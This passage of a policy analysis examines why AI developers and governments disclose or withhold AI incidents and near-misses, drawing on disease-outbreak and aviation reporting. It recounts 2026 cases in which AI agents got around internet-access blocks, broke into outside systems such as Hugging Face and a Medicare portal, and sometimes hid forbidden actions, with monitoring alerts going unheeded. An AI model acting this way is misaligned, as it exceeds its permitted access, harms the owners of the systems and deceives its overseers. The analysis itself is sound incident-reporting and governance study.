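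Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that other countries cannot credibly promise to refrain from imposing trade or travel barriers once an outbreak becomes public. One reason is domestic politics. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed such barriers against WHO advice. Worsnop (2016) argues in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* that governments used them as political cover to avoid losing support at home. A government that received an AI near-miss report could face similar pressure to punish the state that sent it, even if its own engineers found the report useful.

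After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, Britain became the first country to ban flights from southern Africa, and others followed. Critics warned that the bans would discourage countries from reporting future variants. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there, according to *Omicron*. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* describes the episode as an unprecedented breakdown of international norms on travel restrictions.

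Malani and Laxminarayan's model resembles the single-choice calculation above. A country that reports an outbreak receives medical help, which lowers the probability of an epidemic from p₀ to p₁, but it also faces sanctions S. A silent country still faces smaller sanctions, R, because its trading partners suspect that it may have an undetected or hidden outbreak. If an epidemic would cost the country y, it reports when

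S − R ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × y

The left side is the extra penalty for reporting. Sanctions against silent countries reduce that penalty and so encourage disclosure. More accurate diagnostic tests can discourage it, because trading partners then respond more harshly to a positive report and worry less about a country that reports nothing. An agreed severity scale for AI near-misses might have the same drawback, since a confirmed "level 4" event would alarm a rival more than a vague description. The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), finds that informal surveillance is less likely than better testing to discourage disclosure.

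The model also shows why the incentive to report an AI near-miss may be weaker than the incentive to report a disease outbreak. A country that reports an outbreak can receive doctors and vaccines in return, but Developer A has already stopped its AI model and needs no help from the rival.

Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani's *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014) tested how incentives affect reporting, using meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Countries with known outbreaks had reason to fear closer checks on their citizens. The share of countries reporting any cases then fell by about five percentage points a year compared with the earlier trend. From 1996 an international group supplied subsidized vaccines to countries that could show they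 had an epidemic, and the share rose by about six points a year compared with that same trend.

The fall was concentrated outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Countries in the belt could not credibly claim to have no cases, so they had less to gain from silence. Disclosure theory would predict this when outsiders have good reason to expect bad news. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise, and the fall shrinks when the study uses measles reports as a comparison. The WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis along with the vaccines, so incentives may not explain the whole increase.

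Reluctance can also make reports late. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease*, which covers outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, finds that unwillingness to report contributed to delays, in addition to any inability to detect disease. But weak capacity matters too. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists named shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment as well as political barriers. A government that says nothing may not know about the event, just as Developer A's government would not know about the near-miss if the company had kept it to itself.

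The 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS showed the limits of secrecy. A system that searches online news gave the WHO an early alert in November 2002, but China dismissed the WHO's request for more information. China reported the outbreak in February 2003 and later acknowledged that it had begun in mid-November. Late that February, an infected doctor from southern China stayed one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the disease abroad. At the time, the WHO could not normally publish what it learned from unofficial sources unless the affected country confirmed it.

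Governments changed this rule in a reform that took effect in 2007. The WHO can now share unofficial information with other countries if a government fails to cooperate and the risk to public health is large enough. This increases the chance of discovery in the single-choice calculation. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, argues that the change should matter most for politically isolated states, which have the most to gain from silence because they expect harsh border restrictions and little help if they report.

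Ge's data cover 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. After the reform, outbreak reports rose among the states that voted least like the United States at the United Nations, relative to states that voted more like it. She found no such effect for voting distance from China or Russia. The WHO's new power could produce more published reports even if governments were no more willing to cooperate, so Ge removed reports that showed no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. But she counts the reform from 2005, when the rules were not yet binding, so part of the effect may come from the shock of SARS.

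Rivals such as the United States and China are much like Ge's isolated states, since each expects more suspicion than help from the other. Giving an AI agency more power to publish unofficial information might therefore make both more willing to report near-misses. But the WHO's power works because an outbreak produces patients, worried doctors and local news stories. An AI agency with the same power would have little to publish about Developer A unless an employee or the owner of the outside computer came forward.

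## What did developers disclose after the events of 2026, and how fast?

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agent. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. Anthropic then searched its test records and found break-ins by its Claude models. OpenAI searched further back and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June.

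These were incidents, not near-misses, because the models got into systems that belonged to others. They are useful evidence of how developers handle bad news, but developers are probably less open about near-misses, which outsiders are less likely to discover.

### Five events and their dates

The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The Medicare dates, in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Anthropic gave the dates for its first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and described a fourth in a later assessment.

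In the last, less clear-cut event, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this.

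| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who heard first | When it became public | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | The victim's announcement and an alert inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent at a Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September, from the Prime Minister | OpenAI's review after Hugging Face |
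| Claude models at three organizations | From April | 24 July | The testing partner and the victims, 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | Anthropic's review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 at outside systems | January | August | The affected parties | September, from Anthropic | Preparation of records for outside investigators |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | August or earlier | Weeks before publication, according to Reuters | Unclear | 4 September, from outside researchers | The researchers' report |

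### Late detection and late disclosure

A long gap between an event and its disclosure can mean that the developer was unaware of the event or that it knew and had not yet disclosed it. For three of the events, the dates show roughly how much of the gap came from each, counting from the event's first day.

| Event | Before the developer knew | Before it told the victim | Before the public heard |
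|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 more day |
| Claude models at three organizations | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 3 more days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 more days |

Anthropic gives only the month of its earliest incident, hence the range. Its fourth incident went unnoticed for at least six months.

Most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic told the victims three days after finding the break-ins, over a weekend, but the oldest break-in had happened about three months earlier. A rule requiring notice within 48 hours of discovery would have made almost no difference in that case, and could still have left Australia uninformed for 56 days. Such a rule might also discourage developers from searching their records, since the 48 hours would start only when they found something.

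OpenAI was also slow to disclose the Medicare breach. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but only wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that it should have told the affected parties much sooner.

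OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it linked them to the break-in. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. This difference fits the earlier calculation, in which a high chance of discovery makes reporting worthwhile. However, the Medicare breach was also much less serious, and OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of agent runs, so the slower response could partly reflect a long queue.

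### The near-misses inside the incident report

OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face also describes earlier events that nobody outside the company had reported. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to get around a block on internet access and failed. The attempt resembles Developer A's near-miss. OpenAI disclosed it on 26 August, 110 days later, as background to the much larger Hugging Face break-in. Without the break-in, the company might never have disclosed it.

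OpenAI staff had several chances to notice the problem. In late May an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led responders to a serious compromise of an internal system, which they took offline. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

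OpenAI says that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Monitoring produced alerts, but the company lacked a reliable way to get their meaning to the people who could act on it. This failure happened inside the developer, at the first of the three steps in getting a report to a rival.

On 6 July, a day after finding the compromise, OpenAI told one outsider, the maker of the affected software, about the flaw the agents had used. Security engineers have a well-established custom of reporting a software flaw to whoever can repair it, but there was no equivalent custom for reporting what the model had done.

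Anthropic's response suggests how such a report could have helped. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Two of the victims had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. A general warning from OpenAI on 6 July, with no details of the model or the flaw, could have prompted the same search about two weeks earlier, and would have come five days before the intrusion at Hugging Face. This is speculative, because OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what they would have been warning about.

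### How voluntary were the disclosures?

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July has the best claim to be voluntary. No victim had complained, and no journalist is known to have had the story. But OpenAI had already disclosed a worse case, which made it less risky for Anthropic to speak. In its post, Anthropic lists the differences between the two companies' incidents, mostly to its own advantage. A developer with the first such incident would have had nothing to compare it with.

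OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July was only partly voluntary. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the law did not require it. But Hugging Face's investigators already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so the company probably could not have kept its role secret.

Outside researchers made the wiki incident public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks and said nothing. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI may therefore have told a regulator before the researchers published. If it did, the public could not have known, and counting only public disclosures would make the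 company look silent.

The Medicare documents show that a victim may also want silence. On 18 September a ministerial staffer worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The chief information security officer at Services Australia replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach six days later. A government notified of an incident has its own political reasons to control when the public learns of it, and those reasons would be stronger between rivals.

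### Fast accounts and accurate ones

Kwon's reason for waiting had some merit, because early accounts are often wrong. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and published six days after finding its first three incidents. It described them as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulated exercise.

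Anthropic later revised both its count of the incidents and its explanation of them. In August it found test runs that its first search had missed, including the fourth incident, and widened the search to roughly 481 million records. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed, and that its first analysis was weak partly because it had wanted to disclose quickly.

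The first version was still useful, because the victims could secure their systems without knowing why a model had attacked them, and other developers could check their own test environments. A developer that puts the warning and the explanation in one message must either delay the warning or risk having to withdraw the explanation. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information".

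Outsiders could check only part of these accounts. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could remove information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. This is a useful compromise for sensitive material because it gives readers an independent opinion on whether the removed passages matter.

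### What happened to the Australian notification

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for public tips about security flaws. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

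In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says people at OpenAI chose the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia initially treated it the same way, as one more flaw in an old website. Neither side had a procedure for marking the message as an AI incident of interest to ministers.

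The message went astray even though Australia is a close ally of the United States and the company wrote in plain English and offered to brief the agency. A message to a rival could go astray just as easily, and the consequences would be worse if the rival discovered the intrusion before it saw the email.

### The consequences for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has faced visible consequences in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, which set up a task force and began a forensic investigation. The government is also considering whether the breach was illegal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon opened his testimony on 6 October with an apology.

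Both companies also halted some of their own work and carried out reviews. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the Hugging Face break-in. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its records and had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It later gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

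Another developer could learn from this either to disclose sooner or to keep quiet. The Australian criticism was partly about the breach itself and partly about the delay in reporting it, and an earlier email would have prevented only the delay. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency. On that view, the email caused most of OpenAI's trouble in Australia, and a cynical competitor could conclude that silence would have had no consequences. Arnold and Llerena similarly say that companies that volunteer information generally attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

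The wiki case supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI kept quiet in public, but the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and the company had to explain both the event and its silence. Anyone could read that history, whereas the evidence of the Medicare breach was in records that the agency had no particular reason to examine. Developer A's blocked intrusion would leave less evidence than either. The events of 2026 therefore give developers a good reason to disclose whatever outsiders are likely to find, but a much weaker one to disclose near-misses.

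Pressure changed OpenAI's behaviour. After the wiki report, it promised a framework for disclosing such events. By 18 September, news reports described deadlines of six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. If the longer period had started on 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. He attributed this to real-time monitoring of models in training, which also addresses the larger problem of late detection. However, OpenAI made these improvements while under intense scrutiny, and they may not last once that scrutiny fades.

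OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. A legal duty would also bind competitors that disclose less, which would remove some of the disadvantage of disclosing first.

### Events that nobody can count

Any estimate based on the five events above relies on a small, unrepresentative sample, because it can include only events that a developer found and someone disclosed. METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI.

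The selection also makes the measured delays too short. Suppose two models break into outside systems in June, and the developers disclose one case after three months and the other after nine. An average calculated in October would include only the first case and come to three months, when the true average is six. Any count made in July would have left out Anthropic's fourth incident, although it was older than the other three.

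The number of disclosed incidents also doesn't show which developer is safest. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations, but that number depends on both how its agents behaved and how thoroughly the company investigated afterwards, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

All five events involved American developers. None of the accounts cited here describes a comparable disclosure by a Chinese developer, or a case in which Washington or Beijing warned the other about an AI event. This is weak evidence that no such disclosure or warning exists, because most of the accounts come from American and Australian sources and governments may keep such warnings secret. Chinese developers may also have had no such events, had some but failed to detect them, or told only their own government.

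The planned incident channel did not yet exist at the time of these events. Triolo told VOA that it would likely be used if an autonomous agent gained unauthorized access to websites in either country. The Medicare breach would have met that condition if the portal had been Chinese. But in the Australian case, OpenAI notified the Australian agency directly, and the Australian Signals Directorate then contacted the company's local staff. An American company might hesitate to deal so directly with a Chinese ministry, and Washington might object if it did.

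China learned of Anthropic's incidents through the press. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) on 31 July, the day after Anthropic's post. Xinhua named the two Claude models that Anthropic had identified, gave the number of test runs reviewed and described the kinds of security weakness the models had exploited. It also reported that the incidents happened because Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open. With these details, a Chinese developer could have checked its own test environments the same day.

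## What do published research and system cards already tell a rival?

Published research works as an unofficial warning between rivals. When a developer describes a dangerous behaviour it found in testing, researchers in the other country can build a similar test and run it on their own models. If the behaviour appears there too, they can correct it before it does harm. The two governments don't have to agree on anything, and the developer doesn't have to know who its readers are. But the description must be precise enough for others to repeat the test, and they need a model of comparable ability to run it on.

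### What Anthropic announced and withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. It offered the model to a small group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos runs to more than 240 pages and was the company's first for a model that was not generally available.

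Chinese developers could learn a good deal from what Anthropic has published about Mythos. Anthropic reported that the model could, on its own, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not yet know about. It also said that it had found oversights in its own testing late in the process, which put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. In rare cases its models had taken clearly forbidden actions, and in even rarer ones they seemed to hide what they had done. Early signs of strong capabilities had also led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour safety review before staff could use Mythos widely, in case the model damaged internal systems. Another developer could copy that step in about a day.

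Anthropic withheld the model and the details of most of the flaws it found. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many of the flaws were still unpatched or within the period software makers get to repair a flaw before it becomes public.

Anthropic told everyone what Mythos could do, but gave the most urgent remedy, the list of flaws, to its partners first. The general report that would suit Developer A does almost the opposite, passing on the remedy and saying little about what the model can do.

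### How China responded

Chinese technology media mostly believed Anthropic's claims, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated several early reactions. An anonymous security researcher told the outlet X.PIN that Mythos mattered mainly because it would let unskilled people carry out attacks that used to need experts. The researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

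Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were more worried. Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. Chinese security firms would receive neither the list of flaws nor advice on repairing them, so Chinese systems would stay exposed for longer. For open-source software this disadvantage should be temporary, because a repair becomes public as soon as the maintainers release it, but until then Chinese defenders know that dangerous flaws exist without knowing where they are.

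The political reaction was harsher. In June, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated think tank, described the limited release as "an exclusive AI club" and as a reason for China to build technology it controls (*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, 2026). In August, Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that Chinese officials thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons. The officials asked why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes and were considering countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit*. The announcement gave Chinese engineers useful lessons, but it also persuaded some officials that they faced a new American weapon, although the alarm did help bring AI back into official talks.

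### Did anyone act on the warning?

None of the works cited here documents a case in which researchers in one country repeated a test from the other country's system card and published the result. Such tests could still be common, since a developer that finds a rival's problem in its own model can fix it without publishing anything.

The closest example of information passing from the United States to China concerns how to release a model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 after the Mythos announcement, apparently without close scrutiny. In June its cofounder Tang Jie said that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and claimed that the model had beaten Mythos 5, a later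 Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity benchmark.

This time Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Four months earlier, Anthropic had held back a dangerous model and given defenders a head start. The timing makes it plausible that Anthropic influenced Z.ai, but doesn't prove it. Z.ai also had a domestic reason to be careful. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models.

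Americans, in turn, learn about Chinese models mostly by running them. At least seven Chinese developers release capable models with open weights, which anyone can download, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly tested one of them, DeepSeek V4, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in when American models' guardrails stopped them from helping.

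An open model is better evidence than a system card in one way, because a rival can run any test it likes without having to trust the developer's account. But tests on a finished model cannot show what happened while the developer was building it. Developer A's near-miss happened during development, so a rival could download the final model and never learn of it.

### The review of 30 companies

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reviewed 30 American and Chinese companies in *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (17 December 2025). It found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese firms published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or consumers.

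The result depends on counting only what companies tell the public. Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI provider that detects illegal content or misuse of its model must promptly stop it and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). A Chinese company could therefore tell its regulator everything and still count as silent in the review. The institute also judged, in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), that binding rules, including those on incident reporting, gave Chinese firms stronger accountability than Western ones on some indicators. But American engineers can't read confidential reports to a Chinese regulator, so the American Security Project's decision to count only public disclosures is sensible for the narrower question of what a rival can learn from publications.

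It also has a stake in the answer, because it published the review under its AI Imperative 2030 project, which argues that the "open world", led by the United States, must win the AI race. That is a reason to check the count, but the published summary does not give the number of firms from each country, so 60 percent could mean nine of 15 American firms or 12 of 20. The count also depends on which risks the reviewer considered "novel" and which accounts "detailed", and a different reviewer might have judged differently.

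China publishes more about AI risk than the figure of zero suggests. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, released tests of 15 models from three companies. The academy's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymized most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A foreign developer can learn from the anonymized results which problems are common, but not which models have them.

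The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organization Concordia AI have jointly published evaluation results and a framework for managing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. According to the same article, none of the Chinese companies that signed earlier international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. Concordia AI also runs a public platform that monitors frontier models. In August 2026, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

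Chinese agencies issue public warnings too. On 5 February 2026 the industry ministry warned, through a vulnerability database it runs, of relatively high security risks in some versions of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about attacks that manipulate such agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Most of these publications come from institutes and agencies, which can test a model or study its faults but know less than its developer about what went wrong in training. American developers publish more of that information themselves, but four in ten of the American firms in the review did not meet its standard. Nationality is also a poor guide to any one company. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral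 in Europe.

### What the two countries write together

Researchers from both countries also contribute to joint publications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February, reviews the science on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Singer and Munga (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Its contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Foreign readers can also learn about Chinese practice from the report, including the government's 2025 safety framework and voluntary commitments by 17 companies, according to China Daily.

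*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a second joint document, published in July after a meeting in May. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all of whom took part as individuals.

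The contributors agreed that new AI capabilities have raised the number of real-world flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They recommend shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI and, where needed, information sharing even among competitors. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, a plain account of what went wrong and which known precaution was missing would often help a rival without any new science.

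But the Singapore document is a research agenda, and its contributors state that it is not a policy document. A laboratory can learn from it that a problem is neglected, but not that a model nearly escaped from a test last week. The World Internet Conference's report, another joint effort, excludes military uses.

### Where publication fails as a warning

Publication is often late. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, 42 days before the system card appeared. That delay probably still left Chinese developers time to prepare. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind on average, which would leave around five and a half months' notice. The Singapore document puts open models between three and 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. With a three-month gap, the same delay would leave only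 about seven weeks.

Developers also choose what to include. Anthropic acknowledged that its judgements of what a model can do depend increasingly on subjective assessment, and a foreign reader cannot examine the records behind those judgements. Even a careful account can contain errors. Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos card the day after publication because a different model had produced it.

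The largest gap in the published record is models that companies keep internal. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos because it considered the model important to document, but another developer could restrict a model and publish nothing. The Hugging Face break-in came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had kept internal. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers quite possibly have very good private systems too (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). He was guessing, and outsiders have no easy way to check.

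Nobody has to reply to a publication, either. Anthropic cannot tell whether a Chinese developer has found the same behaviour in its own models, and Chinese officials who read about Mythos had no agreed place to send their questions. After the May summit between the two presidents, Elmgren and Koh wrote in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that no dedicated channel for urgent AI incidents existed. Unnamed sources made the officials' worries public four months after the Mythos announcement, when the officials were already considering countermeasures.

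### Does publication help imitators?

American companies already accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, the think-tank researcher Yusuf Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, had made such accusations. He also said that DeepSeek had used distillation to create R1. The DeepSeek paper he cited describes using external data to improve the model, which falls short of an admission of copying.

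The dispute had reached both governments by the summer. In July Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model said to rival the best American ones. China's Commerce Ministry warned it would take "all necessary measures" in response, according to The Next Web.

A system card is of little use for distillation, which requires many answers from the model itself, so Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos and still publish a long account of its behaviour. An accidental leak can reveal much more than a card. In late March Anthropic exposed over 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its programming tool, and one security researcher thought this would help adversaries catch up.

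A system card can still help an imitator by showing that a capability is achievable. In the June prediction, Tang used Mythos as the standard for Chinese developers to match. Publishing the safety lessons, such as the 24-hour review before internal use, carries much less of this risk.

Fear of distillation could nevertheless make developers publish less. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, argued in its article on Mythos that when developers stop selling their best models, followers lose outputs they could train on and find it harder to learn how those models work or solve problems. It also argued that the leading companies would become more secretive to prevent leaks. If that happens, Chinese developers will lose warnings as well as training data, and American developers will have fewer chances to learn that a rival has run into the same danger.

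## Why do pilots and airlines report, and what crosses borders?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The investigation exposed this lack of information sharing, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by creating a national reporting program, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

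### One report through the American system

Suppose a first officer misreads an instruction, and her airliner climbs 400 feet above its assigned altitude before she corrects it. No other aircraft is nearby. She has probably broken a federal rule, and a controller may have seen the climb on radar. She can describe the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which accepts reports from anyone, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics.

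Her report goes to the space agency NASA, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes as a third party. The FAA tried to collect reports itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in April 1976. It knows aviation well and has no power to punish anyone. Its analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics.

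An analyst reads the report and can phone the first officer if something is unclear. The analyst then removes anything that could identify her but keeps the details of the event, according to *CALLBACK*, NASA's newsletter for the program. NASA detaches the part of the form with her contact details and sends it back to her, according to the aviation podcast Ready For Takeoff. If the report points to a wider hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it.

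The returned slip also protects her. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar and opens a case, she can use the slip to prove that she reported in time, and NASA never has to tell the FAA who its reporters are. The FAA then waives the penalty if she meets four conditions, which NASA (2021) sets out in a presentation:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
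- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- She filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

A federal rule also stops the FAA from using the report itself as evidence against her, a form of use immunity. But the FAA can still record the violation, as the law firm Shackelford points out. So someone who has used the waiver must usually wait five years before using it again.

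The waiver gives the first officer a self-interested reason to file. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the FAA will learn of the mistake and that the usual penalty is a 60-day suspension. Filing takes perhaps half an hour and saves the first officer an expected 18 days of lost work. AOPA says that pilots often file to get the waiver. The benefit shrinks as the chance of discovery falls, so the same offer would give Developer A less reason to report, because outsiders would probably never find out about its near-miss.

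ASRS does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one anyway, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name still on it. Accidents have their own investigators, who can collect wreckage and recordings without anyone's confession, whereas ASRS is for events that would otherwise leave little trace.

The FAA moved to narrow the protection in 1979, and a critic quoted at congressional hearings called the removal of immunity "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance". Pilots kept reporting, and NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month, with over 2.3 million in total. This suggests that limited protection can be enough to keep pilots reporting, although air traffic has also grown since 1979 and filing has become easier.

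### Have the reports changed anything?

NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. In an alert, NASA asks the recipient to evaluate a hazard and consider correcting it, but it can't compel anyone to act. The count therefore shows that the system finds problems, but it doesn't measure how often anyone fixed them.

The reports are also a poor basis for statistics. NASA warns that near-collisions may seem more common in one area only because pilots there know about ASRS and are more willing to use it. The number of reports about a type of event is a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is. American flying became much safer over the same decades, but radar, collision warnings and training also improved, so report counts alone cannot show how much ASRS contributed.

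Even a fall in reports is hard to interpret. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's reporting program for smaller operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations, including the season, better safety and lower participation.

### Just culture

The FAA's waiver reflects a principle called just culture. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 defines it as a culture that does not punish people for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The principle protects the first officer who misread an instruction, but not a pilot who flew drunk.

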